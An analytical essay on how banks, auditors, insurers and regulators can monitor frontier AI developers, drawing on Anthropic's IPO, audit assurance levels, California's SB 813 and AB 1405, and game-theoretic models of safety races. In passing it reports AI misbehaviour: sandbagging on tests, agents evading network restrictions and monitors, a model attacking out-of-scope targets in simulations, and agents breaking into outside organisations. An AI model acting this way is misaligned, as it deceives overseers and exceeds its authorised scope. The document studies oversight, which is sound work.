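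Courts expect underwriters to verify what managers tell them. In Escott v. BarChris (1968), a case about a bowling-alley builder, the judge faulted the underwriters for accepting managers' answers without checking them against company records. After the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed in 2002, another judge ruled that warning signs could oblige banks to question even audited accounts. The banks that had sold WorldCom's bonds paid about $6 billion to settle.

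The sums in Anthropic's case could be larger. It sold 980 million shares at $83. If investors learned that a safety claim was false and the price fell to $60, buyers could seek up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion in total, minus any part of the fall that had other causes. Each bank's liability is limited to the price of the shares it underwrote, but a bank that underwrote a tenth of the sale could still be liable for about $8 billion. Companies usually promise to reimburse their underwriters, but courts have often refused to enforce such promises, and a developer ruined by an accident could not pay.

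Banks still have reasons to go easy on the company. Outlook Business' *Anthropic may expand credit facility beyond 10 bn ahead of IPO* explains that banks that make larger loans before a share sale often get bigger roles in it. Morgan Stanley led Anthropic's credit line and, with Goldman Sachs, its share sale. A bank that asked awkward questions about the loan might have lost the fees from the sale.

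### The safety claims in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic did make safety claims that the banks had to check. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that the company told investors it has strict guardrails and trusted-access programmes to block misuse. Whether those guardrails exist and work roughly as described is a factual question that a bank could hire specialists to test. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the founders' statement that Anthropic is "a deeply values-driven organization", which is probably too vague for anyone to sue over.

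A company that writes that it believes a model is safe enough to release is stating an opinion, and it isn't liable just because the model later causes harm. But the Supreme Court held in Omnicare (2015) that an opinion can mislead if the company doesn't believe it, or leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to know. A developer that called a model safe while hiding a failed test could therefore be liable.

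Anthropic's warnings reduce this danger for the company and its banks. Courts have criticised companies for describing a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened. Anthropic avoids that in its first risk factor, which begins "Our models have in the past behaved, and may in the future behave". In a draft of the prospectus, it also admitted that its models may recognise when they are being tested, which limits its ability to judge their safety. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that the draft gave no figure for safety spending. Anthropic had reported elsewhere that safety work took about 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July.

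The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) explains that staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission read a prospectus before the sale and can ask the company to substantiate its claims. Anthropic published seven versions of its prospectus. In The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer compared them and noticed that a claim of "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history" had disappeared and that the revenue measures had become more cautious. He inferred that the staff had asked for these changes, but their letters were not yet public. None of the edits he singled out concerned the models' safety.

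Banks don't publish their investigations either, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone tested Anthropic's guardrails for the banks. Section 11 gives the banks a strong reason to check that the safeguards are described accurately, but a developer can satisfy it by accurately disclosing weak safeguards. Its damages go to people who bought shares, so a hospital attacked by a rogue agent could not claim any.

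If a developer included an independent safety auditor's report in its registration statement, with the auditor's consent, the auditor could become liable to investors as an expert. The underwriting banks would then have a lighter duty to check that part themselves, so they would have a reason to ask for the report.

OpenAI has not yet made any safety claims in a public registration statement. It filed confidentially in June 2026 and does not plan to sell shares to the public until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026). Until then it raises money through private sales, which Section 11 does not cover. Private investors can still sue for fraud, but under the main federal rule they must prove the company deceived them knowingly or recklessly.

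## What can auditors and licensed verifiers check today?

An underwriting bank has to check that a developer describes its safeguards accurately, and a safety auditor can also judge whether those safeguards are good enough. Brundage and colleagues (January 2026) call these tasks verification and evaluation, and include both in a full audit. If a developer says that two people must approve any copying of model weights, verification means looking for the approvals in the access logs, and evaluation means judging whether requiring two approvals would stop a determined thief.

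Evaluation is harder today because the field has no detailed, agreed criteria. Auditors can use the law, industry practice and the company's own policies, but a company can comply fully with its own policy even if that policy is weak. The standard also affects which harms an audit covers. Brundage and colleagues want audits to include harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, which California's and New York's frontier AI laws leave out.

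They surveyed the assessments that existed in December 2025 and concluded that none was an audit in this full sense. Most assessors could only use a model as an ordinary customer would. Assessors measured what the model could do and paid much less attention to how the company managed its risks. Each assessment covered a single moment, and developers often updated their systems afterwards without inviting the assessors back. Contracts were confidential, and some developers did not even name the assessors they had used.

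### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL). At higher levels, auditors have more time and access, so they can draw more confident conclusions.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What it should catch | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents | Obvious dangers and glaring gaps in that system | Gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
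| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Parts of the inner workings of key systems; samples of training logs; incident records; staff in several departments | Carelessness and cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; hidden systems; skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, records and relevant staff; major decisions as they happen | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment itself |
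| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced visits by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The step from AAL-2 to AAL-3 matters most to anyone who distrusts the developer, because an AAL-2 auditor gathers its own evidence but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it.

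Brundage and colleagues recommend at least AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of 2026, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be feasible in 2027 if serious investment began soon. They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 several million dollars a year. Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at the revenue Mowshowitz reports, so the fee is a minor obstacle compared with the shortage of auditors, the developer's reluctance to share secrets and any delay to a release.

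The assurance levels express confidence in words, without error rates. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often separate auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Until someone does that, readers can infer more from "moderate assurance" about how much work the auditor did than about how often the auditor's conclusions are right.

### One claim, from evidence to finding

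In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4, and METR reviewed it. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first AAL-1 audits. One claim METR (2025) examined was that the model was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that took more than tens of minutes of independent work. If so, the model would probably have struggled to carry out a long, complicated plot.

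An auditor starting from scratch would first need to define "unreliable" in measurable terms. It might decide that the claim holds if the model completes fewer than half of a set of tasks that take a skilled person four hours. Writing this threshold down before seeing any results stops the auditor or the developer from choosing a convenient one later.

Suppose the model then completes 10 of 50 such tasks. Allowing for chance, its true success rate is probably between 11% and 33%, so the claim looks sound. But the model may have lacked good tools or failed on purpose (known as sandbagging). The auditor reads the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate failure and repeats the test with better tools. If the model completes 20 tasks this time, the likely range is 28% to 54%, and the auditor can no longer rule out a success rate above half.

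The auditor must also check whether the claim supports the developer's conclusion. A model that succeeds 40% of the time is too unreliable to be a good worker, but it would still be dangerous as a saboteur if it could try repeatedly without anyone noticing. Anthropic also claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning or the evidence of its actions, and much of the safety argument would depend on that claim.

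Before the report is final, the developer can correct factual errors and object to the conclusions, and the auditor records the objections. Brundage and colleagues want the report to state its scope, assurance level, reasoning and limitations. The auditor would also confirm, in the public summary, that the summary is fair. For the sabotage review, METR read Anthropic's unredacted report, agreed with its assessment of the risk and published its own account.

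A finding like this can quickly become outdated. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete half the tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours. A certificate that relied on Opus 4's weakness at long tasks would not have been valid for the newer model. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions change.

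### Outside assessors in 2026

METR did much of the outside work that became public in 2026. It lists a March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. That month it also reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. That work lasted no longer than a typical AAL-1 audit, but it examined internal defences that customers never see. METR also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. After the July attack on Hugging Face, it investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved and coordinated.

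METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it access and free use of their models. It therefore has no fee to lose by writing a critical report. But it can review internal systems only with the developer's permission, and a developer that disliked a report could refuse permission the next time.

METR publishes its reviews, but some come out slowly. Its review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report came out on 8 May. Other assessors may not be allowed to publish theirs. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of assessors, asks users of its standard to disclose limits on access and publication, so that readers can tell whether an assessor found nothing wrong or was not allowed to report a problem.

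Governments test models too. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks switched off. In a simulation, the model attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). The institute published these results on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. Customers got a version with the filters on, so the results are better evidence of the danger if those filters fail than of the danger in ordinary use.

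In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator who works inside a company can follow a decision while staff are still debating it, whereas a visitor usually sees only the final document. If the evaluators can open any record and question anyone, the arrangement could approach AAL-3. But AAL-3 also requires that someone other than the developer pays the auditor. If a developer chose and paid its evaluators and approved what they published, they would be well-informed consultants rather than independent auditors.

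### Verifiers with a government licence

Some proposals would give private assessors an official role. In Hadfield and Clark's compulsory scheme, which they call regulatory markets, the government sets the outcomes that licensed private regulators must achieve. It has to judge whether they achieve them, but it doesn't need to know how to test a model. Judging this is still difficult when the desired outcome is the absence of a rare disaster.

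Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers that chose to be certified by a licensed private body would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. This protection gives developers a reason to join, but it weakens insurers' reason to inspect them, since insurers would no longer pay claims over that misuse.

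Fathom, a non-profit, has promoted a similar idea through model legislation. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of California's bill on independent verification organizations. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes summaries of the bill's earlier drafts. Under one draft, the state's Attorney General would have approved private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise.

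Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad liability shield in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. (Ball and Fathom's Bri Treece are among the co-authors, though the paper notes that not every author endorses every claim.) A shield limited to misuse that even good safeguards could not have prevented would do less damage.

### What California signed

The governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026 as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, according to the official text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), so reports that it failed are wrong. AB 1405, which regulates AI auditors, became Chapter 178 on the same day, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). AB 1405 had stalled in committee in August 2025, which may explain reports that it had failed too.

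Some accounts of the signing also describe an older version of SB 813. The final text assigns the writing of voluntary safety standards to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, not to a new commission as Gizmodo reported. The bill included the commission as late as July. The final text also drops the presumption of reasonable care. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

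SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier. The agency has until January 2028 to decide how organisations qualify as verifiers and when they should lose that status. Grounds for removal will include conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and poor cybersecurity. A verifier may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers have knowledge the state lacks, but their employers have an interest in easy standards.

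AB 1405 covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. From January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out these audits. The covered audits probably include checks of whether a developer follows the safety framework required by California's 2025 frontier AI law, but not voluntary tests that no state law requires.

In its report to the company, the auditor must list any deficiencies, suggest remedies, state whether the company followed its own safety rules and disclose what it could not examine. That disclosure makes it harder for a developer to present a narrow audit as a broad one. Auditors cannot assess their own work or assign people to an audit who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. The final law forbids individual auditors to seek or accept a job at the company only during the audit, so they could still do so once the report was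 finished. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from joining the company for a year after an audit.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so its entries in the table show what happens if the companies agree to nothing further.

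| | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | What becomes public? | What follows a bad finding? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 813 | The developer, if it wants one | Usually the developer, at market rates | The state's criteria for verifiers, but not necessarily any audit result | No automatic penalty; the audit may matter in a lawsuit |
| AB 1405 | The company, since the state assigns nobody | Usually the company | The auditor's registration details; the audit report goes to the company | The auditor recommends repairs; any penalty comes from other laws |
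| White House accord | Each company | Each company | Whatever the company chooses | Whatever the company chooses |

Both California laws are stricter with auditors than with the companies they inspect. A registered auditor that breaks AB 1405 can lose its registration and face action by the Attorney General, and members of the public can report its misconduct. But neither law requires audit reports to be sent to the state or provides for routine rechecks like the one in Gujarat, so officials may not learn of a false report unless somebody complains. The same questions about choice, payment, publication and penalties apply to the federal FRONTIER Act, Illinois's SB 315 and Connecticut's pilot.

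### One report for several readers

Others can obtain an audit report by contract even if the auditor gives it only to the developer. An insurer can refuse to quote a price without it, a bank can make it a condition of a loan, and a large customer can ask for it before buying. Sharing the report saves each of them from doing its own inspection, but they need different information from it.

Suppose an AAL-2 audit finds that a developer's public model is well protected but that its internal agents can get around a network restriction. An insurer covering harm to third parties would want to know how often the agents had done this and who could have been hurt, and it might demand a repair within 60 days. A lender would mainly ask whether the worst accident could bankrupt the company, and it could add a covenant requiring the developer to keep an AAL-2 audit current. A hospital using the public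 model would want to know which version the auditor tested and how it performed on medical tasks, which a general audit might not cover.

One set of evidence could support all three, with a separate section for each reader. The certificate's conditions could make it lapse if, for example, the developer gave its agents a new tool. The auditor could then notify everyone who relied on the certificate, so that the insurer could suspend cover for that system and the lender could ask for a new audit. Brundage and colleagues also expect insurers of businesses that build on frontier models to offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models, which could give customers a financial reason to prefer an audited developer.

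Someone who relies on an audit commissioned by another party may have no legal claim if the auditor was careless. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's Supreme Court held that an accounting firm generally owed no duty of care to investors who were not its clients. The court made an exception for people the auditor intended to influence, who can sue over false statements the auditor had no good reason to believe. Insurers and lenders would therefore be wise to have the auditor's contract name them as intended readers.

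The auditor would probably want a cap on its liability in return. It might earn $1 million for a report that insurers, lenders and customers had staked billions on. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors facing such claims will turn down the riskiest developers, which need inspection most. A cap would keep auditors in the market, but if it were low, the report's readers would have to rely on rechecks to catch careless work.

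Sharing a report also means that one bad finding could raise the developer's premium, breach a loan covenant and delay a sale. The developer would then have a stronger reason to fix the fault, but also to pressure the auditor. If losing an investment-grade rating would cost $1 billion a year in interest, the developer could offer an auditor future work worth far more than a $1 million audit. The report's readers could reduce that danger by choosing and paying the auditor together, though the developer would still control access. Split equally among 20 insurers and lenders, a $1 million audit would cost each $50,000.

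## How does competition between developers affect the monitor?

A developer that delays a release to satisfy a monitor can lose customers to a rival. Suppose an insurer wants another month of testing, and the wait would cost the developer $1 billion in sales. Anthropic takes in that much in five and a half days, at the revenue Mowshowitz reports. In the earlier example, a safety team that halved the chance of a $10 billion accident lowered the premium by $20 million a year. If a month of testing achieved as much, a year's discount would equal 2% of the lost sales. Even if only a fifth of those sales were profit, the developer would lose $200 million, ten times that discount.

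Most of that loss is a gain for rivals, because customers who don't want to wait buy a similar model from them. Delay therefore costs one company much more than it costs the industry as a whole, and a condition that no developer would accept alone may be cheap if all must meet it.

### One developer or both

Suppose developers A and B each expect to make $5 billion from a new model. If both spend an extra month on testing, each loses $50 million because sales start later. If only one spends the extra month, $1 billion of its profit goes to the other. Each untested release has a 2% chance of causing an accident that frightens customers and costs both developers $5 billion, whichever was to blame. An untested release therefore costs each developer $100 million on average.

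| Expected profit | B tests first | B releases now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tests first | A $4.95 billion, B $4.95 billion | A $3.9 billion, B $5.9 billion |
| A releases now | A $5.9 billion, B $3.9 billion | A $4.8 billion, B $4.8 billion |

Each developer makes more by releasing now, whatever the other does. So both release untested models and make $4.8 billion each, which is $150 million less than if both had tested.

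If an insurer requires the test only from A, A's profit falls from $4.8 billion to $3.9 billion, so A would drop the insurer unless the policy was worth at least $900 million to it. Some of A's customers would also move to B's untested model, which would undo part of the safety benefit. But if both developers need the insurer's approval, each makes $4.95 billion, more than it would with no condition. The insurer then doesn't have to offer a discount, as long as each developer trusts it to hold the other to the same rule.

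That trust depends on the monitor catching developers that cheat. A developer that secretly skipped the test while its rival waited would gain $950 million. If the monitor catches half of such cases, the penalty has to be at least $1.9 billion to deter cheating. No auditor could collect a fine of that size, but a developer might lose that much in sales if large customers required a certificate and the monitor withdrew it.

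### Falling behind or being sued

The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric studied how the most likely cause of a company's failure affects how careful it is. In their model, as Trout explains it, the owners of a failed company lose its future profits as well as its assets, so they want it to survive. The company might fail because business is poor or because an accident leaves it with debts it can't pay.

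For example, take a start-up whose future profits are worth $50 billion. Each year it has a 10% chance of falling fatally behind its rivals and a 0.4% chance of a ruinous accident. More testing would halve the chance of an accident, but the delay would raise the chance of falling behind to 11%. The start-up would then be about 0.8 percentage points more likely to fail, which costs its owners $400 million on average. The testing would improve its chance of survival only if it raised the risk of falling behind by less than 0.2 points.

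The motive to protect future profits can also make a company with a secure market too careful. If a $2 billion court judgment would bankrupt it and cost the owners $50 billion in future profits, they would spend more on avoiding the accident than the victims' losses justify. Trout cites studies in which companies with thin profit margins had less safe products or more injured workers. These findings fit the model, though a company short of money might also cut safety spending because it can't borrow.

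Evans and Gilpatric doubt that insurance would help companies in financial trouble, and would rather require them to hold a minimum amount of assets. Trout replies that a higher minimum could push more companies towards closure, since they would have to stop operating sooner. He adds that insurers can set safety rules or refuse cover as well as change prices. He expects insurers to prevent the worst neglect in these cases, but not to bring about the ideal level of care.

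In December 2025, Trout thought that AI start-ups that were quickly spending investors' money would fear their rivals more than a rare lawsuit. Anthropic has since become much richer, so a single slow quarter would not ruin it. But it can meet its spending commitments only if it keeps growing, so it still has a strong reason to fear falling behind.

### Research that rivals can copy

Competition also reduces what a developer gains from safety research. In the earlier example, a $30 million safeguard would save each of five developers $10 million in claims, so none would pay for it alone. A single company with the sales of all five would save $50 million, so it would fund the research.

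Copying makes this worse, since a rival that learns of the safeguard can benefit from it without paying to develop it. The safeguard is also hard to keep secret. Trout notes that California, where many AI researchers work, does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

Developers have more reason to fund research that also improves their products than research that only helps prevent a disaster that may never happen, because better products bring in customers. Trout's example is hallucination, the tendency of AI models to present invented claims as fact. A developer that fixed it could sell to banks and other customers that can't tolerate such mistakes.

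Trout cites reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous abilities, or ran them only after release, as evidence that developers neglect rare disasters. He also cites OpenAI's disbanding of its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future systems more capable than people. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, about 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. When the question mentioned everyday problems such as biased decisions, as many wanted more research, but fewer wanted "much more", which suggests that they were most worried about catastrophes. This evidence doesn't show that competition caused the neglect, since a monopolist might also ignore a disaster it had never seen.

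An insurer covering every developer would have more reason to fund safety research, but Trout expects it to pay only for work that is relevant to its clients' existing products, such as methods for controlling AI agents that may be untrustworthy. It would have little reason to fund an entirely new and safer way of building AI.

### Sharing an inspector with a rival

In October 1989 the accounting firm that audited Coca-Cola merged with the one that audited PepsiCo. Coca-Cola objected to sharing an auditor with its rival, and within months the merged firm, Ernst & Young, dropped PepsiCo as a client. A safety inspector at an AI developer would see secrets at least as valuable, including unreleased models, training methods and launch plans.

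Investment banks that sell companies' shares and bonds face the same objection. *Competition and the Structure of Vertical Relationships in Capital Markets* (Asker and Ljungqvist, 2010) found that companies avoid sharing a bank with others in their industry, but only if they compete with them. A 2008 draft by Asker and Ljungqvist reports that, over three decades, rarely more than 5% to 10% of American underwriting banks had more than one share-issuing client among the largest companies in an industry.

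To check whether this was deliberate, they looked at bank mergers. When a merger meant that a company would share its bank with another large company in its industry, it was around 30 percentage points more likely than average to switch banks. Only 12 of 202 mergers created such overlaps among large share issuers, and 19 among bond issuers, so the estimate rests on fairly few mergers.

Asker and Ljungqvist studied industries that the government deregulated and found that companies started to avoid sharing a bank only when deregulation made them direct competitors. This suggests that they feared leaks rather than neglect by a busy bank, which would have been a problem before deregulation too. Banks also raised their fees after deregulation, apparently because each company now had fewer banks it was willing to use. An AI monitor might likewise be able to charge more if developers refused to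 use one that worked for a rival.

Daniel Aobdia's dissertation, *Sharing Suppliers and Information Spillovers*, found the same reluctance among companies choosing an auditor, especially in industries with few competitors. Frontier AI developers have few competitors, so they should be very reluctant. Aobdia also found signs that auditors carry information from one client to another, but Kleppe (2020) noted in *Auditor Information Spillovers and Company Operating Performance* that direct evidence is scarce.

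An AI monitor could reduce the problem by assigning different people to OpenAI and Anthropic. Kang, Lennox and Pandey found in *Client Concerns About Information Spillovers from Sharing Audit Partners* that companies worried about leaks avoided sharing an audit partner, the senior accountant in charge, but not an audit office. However, separate teams would each learn less. Where companies were not worried about leaks, sharing a partner could mean lower fees and fewer errors in the accounts.

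OpenAI and Anthropic already share some intermediaries. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley advise both on their share sales, and METR has reviewed the work of both. Few organisations are qualified, so a developer that rejected all those that worked for a rival might have none left. The fear of leaks is therefore more likely to limit what a shared monitor can see than to prevent developers from sharing one.

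### When rivalry helps the monitor

Competition can make developers want an audit if customers care about the result. Suppose two models cost the same, and an auditor confirms that one makes half as many mistakes when reading prescriptions. Hospitals will prefer that model, and the other developer will have to improve its model or explain why it has no audit. This pressure works best for mistakes that customers can notice or measure, and hardly at all for a disaster that would mainly hurt people other than the customers.

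A monitor with several clients can also compare them. Suppose four developers each record 20 to 30 attempts by agents to get around a restriction per million tasks, while a fifth records two. The fifth may have better safeguards, or it may have missed most of the attempts, so an inspector knows what to check first. If the figure jumps at all five developers after they adopt a new training method, the method is the likely cause, whereas a jump at only one is more likely to come from something that company did. Comparisons are therefore more useful when developers are similar, although the same similarity makes it hard for an insurer to spread its risk. Comparisons can't expose a danger that all five developers have failed to record.

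An insurer that covers all the competing developers has little reason to favour one of them. As Trout writes, "Insurers don't care which policyholder wins in a competition." An insurer that covered only one developer might relax a rule to help it catch up, but a shared insurer would gain nothing by doing so. Some other intermediaries do have a reason to favour one developer. Amazon and Broadcom lend to Anthropic or guarantee its debts, and both profit if it grows faster than its rivals.

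An insurer's neutrality doesn't by itself slow the race between developers. Trout points out that if an insurer only charges each developer a premium equal to its expected claims, every developer faces the same choice between speed and safety as before. The insurer changes the outcome when it does something the developers would not do themselves, such as enforcing a minimum standard or paying for safety research.

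### One company's accident

Rivals also have a reason to care about each other's safety, because the public may blame the whole industry for one company's accident. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. In the United States, the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer after the 1979 accident, and embarrassing details about both companies began to come out. The two sides abruptly settled, and Trout says that other nuclear plant owners had pressed them to do so. Because they shared a reputation, those owners had a reason to limit bad publicity as well as to prevent accidents. By the time of the settlement, the owners had also accepted inspections by their peers, which probably did more for safety.

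Each developer would still like the others to protect the industry's reputation. In the payoff table, an accident costs each developer $5 billion, and both release untested models anyway. The loss would have to exceed about $50 billion each before fear of an accident made them wait. Investors have shown no such fear so far. Anthropic's share sale valued the company at around $2 trillion only months after AI agents broke into several outside organisations.

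Even developers that care only about the public good can do harm by acting separately, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose each of five developers has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that its dangerous new model is safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one releases a dangerous model. Trout suggests a mutual insurer as a partial remedy. Its members elect the board, so they would have some say over one another's conduct. But a developer could also use its vote to hold back a rival's safe product.

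### Paying inspectors in a race

The way a government pays inspectors can determine whether they slow the race between AI developers at all. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) mathematically models the scheme Hadfield and Clark propose, in which AI companies must hire a licensed private regulator.

The model has 50 private regulators and 50 AI companies, and a government decides how to pay the regulators. Each regulator first chooses whether to invest in good tests. In the main example, good tests cost 1 unit and catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a regulator that doesn't invest spends nothing and catches no unsafe companies.

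The companies see which choice their regulator has made and then race in pairs to be first with a new AI system. A company can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only if its regulator has good tests. An unsafe company works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but has a 60% chance of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. If the regulator catches an unsafe company, that company must slow to half the speed of a safe one.

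Bova and colleagues compare two ways of paying the regulators. Under a "bounty", the government pays only when a regulator catches an unsafe company. Under what they call a "vigilant" incentive, it pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that let an unsafe company through. With a payment of 1.2 units, the regulators end up with these profits:

| What the companies do | Bounty, good tests | Bounty, no tests | Vigilant, good tests | Vigilant, no tests |
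| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator has good tests | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row shows why the bounty fails. When the regulator has good tests, the companies choose to be safe, so it catches nobody and has no income. It then stops investing in tests, and the companies go back to being unsafe. A bigger bounty doesn't solve this, because a regulator that deters every company never collects one. Under the vigilant incentive, a regulator with good tests makes a profit of 0.2 when it deters the companies, while one without tests makes nothing. This incentive works as long as the payment is larger than the cost of the tests.

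The vigilant incentive also has a weakness, shown in the top row. If companies are safe whatever happens, a regulator can save money by dropping its tests. Some companies then discover that they can get away with being unsafe. Because of this cycle, not every regulator in the simulations kept good tests, even where society needed them.

Bova and colleagues also modelled a government inspector that caught unsafe companies as often as a good private regulator did. The inspector deterred all the unsafe behaviour that society would want to prevent, but it also slowed companies down when, in the model, the benefits of speed outweighed the danger. For that reason, they still prefer private regulators.

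That conclusion depends heavily on which harms the model counts. In the basic version, a disaster harms only the company that causes it. That is why regulation mostly does more harm than good in one of Bova and colleagues' illustrations, even though the average disaster risk is 50%. When they add large losses to the public, slowing companies down too much is no longer an important concern. Frontier AI could do great harm to bystanders, so the version with public losses is more relevant, and it weakens the case for private regulators over a government inspector.

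The model also assumes that companies learn by copying the most successful ones, which is less plausible for a handful of developers that can plan ahead and bargain. The government also still needs to recheck the regulators' work to find out which of them missed something.

The comparison still helps in judging real intermediaries. An insurer's incentive resembles the vigilant incentive, because the insurer keeps the premium when nothing goes wrong and pays claims if it missed a serious danger. An auditor whose reputation depends on exposing scandals has an incentive closer to the bounty. Bova and colleagues warn against reputation systems that reward inspectors only for the faults they find, because an inspector that makes companies careful will find fewer faults.

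### Two promises in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This fits the payoff table, in which a developer that waits while its rival goes ahead gets the worst result. A large lead reduces what it loses by waiting. Anthropic was able to drop the promise on its own because the promise was part of its own policy. If the same promise had been in a contract with a lender or insurer, Anthropic would have needed that party's consent to remove it.

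Competition may also help to spread commitments to monitoring. In September, OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's pledge on embedded evaluators, perhaps because it would have looked less careful if it had refused. Dario Amodei had also called for companies to coordinate on the pace of progress and for countries to cooperate, but Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Hosting evaluators need not delay a release, so a developer risks little by going first. A developer that agrees to slow down loses much more if its rivals don't follow, and neither company committed itself to slowing down. The pledges are weak evidence of better monitoring until the evaluators are at work.

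Developers sometimes delay a release even when their competitors do not. Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had reason to expect that another accident would harm it more than a late release. The payoff table describes what competition encourages, but a company with enough to lose from an accident may still wait.

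### Rivals abroad

A foreign developer outside the scheme can take customers from everyone inside it. In the payoff table, A and B each gain only $150 million when both have to test. If a foreign company took more than that from each of them during the extra month, both would have a reason to oppose the condition. It might still be good for the public, because the table leaves out harm to bystanders.

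A government can narrow this gap by applying the rules to everyone who sells in its market. The EU's AI Act covers systems sold or used in the EU wherever the company is based. Hadfield and Clark also expect private regulators to work internationally, with a licence from each government whose market they serve. One inspection could then support approval in several countries if their requirements were similar. A country that wanted unusual rules might have to pay extra for inspections or do them itself.

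Rules on sales have less effect on a foreign developer that lets anyone download its model's weights, since it may have no local sales to lose. A monitor could still influence the businesses that use the model, for example by refusing to insure a hospital that runs an uninspected model. But the monitor would have no such influence over how the developer trained or tested the model.

Foreign competition weakens a monitor more if many customers would switch to foreign models. A bank or defence ministry might refuse to use one for security reasons, while a small software company might switch in an afternoon. Developers have an incentive to exaggerate the threat, so a monitor should ask for evidence of lost customers before it relaxes a condition.

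### Antitrust limits

Competition law makes it risky for developers to agree among themselves to slow down. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint delay could count as one because it keeps products off the market. Intending to protect the public is a weak defence. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work, but the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger.

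A shared monitor doesn't automatically remove the antitrust risk. Toys "R" Us persuaded several toy makers to restrict what they sold to discount warehouses, and each agreed on the understanding that its rivals would do the same. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that the toy makers had made an illegal agreement, organised by the retailer. A developer that tells its insurer "we will wait if the others wait" could create a similar risk, even though the payoff table shows that each developer needs this promise from the other.

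Companies can also use safety standards to shut out competitors. Makers of steel electrical conduit once packed a standards association's meeting with people who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its code. In Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head (1988), the Supreme Court held that one of those makers was not immune from an antitrust lawsuit. The same abuse could occur at a mutual insurer whose members voted on a rival's new model. It would be safer for independent staff to decide, using published tests that apply to every member.

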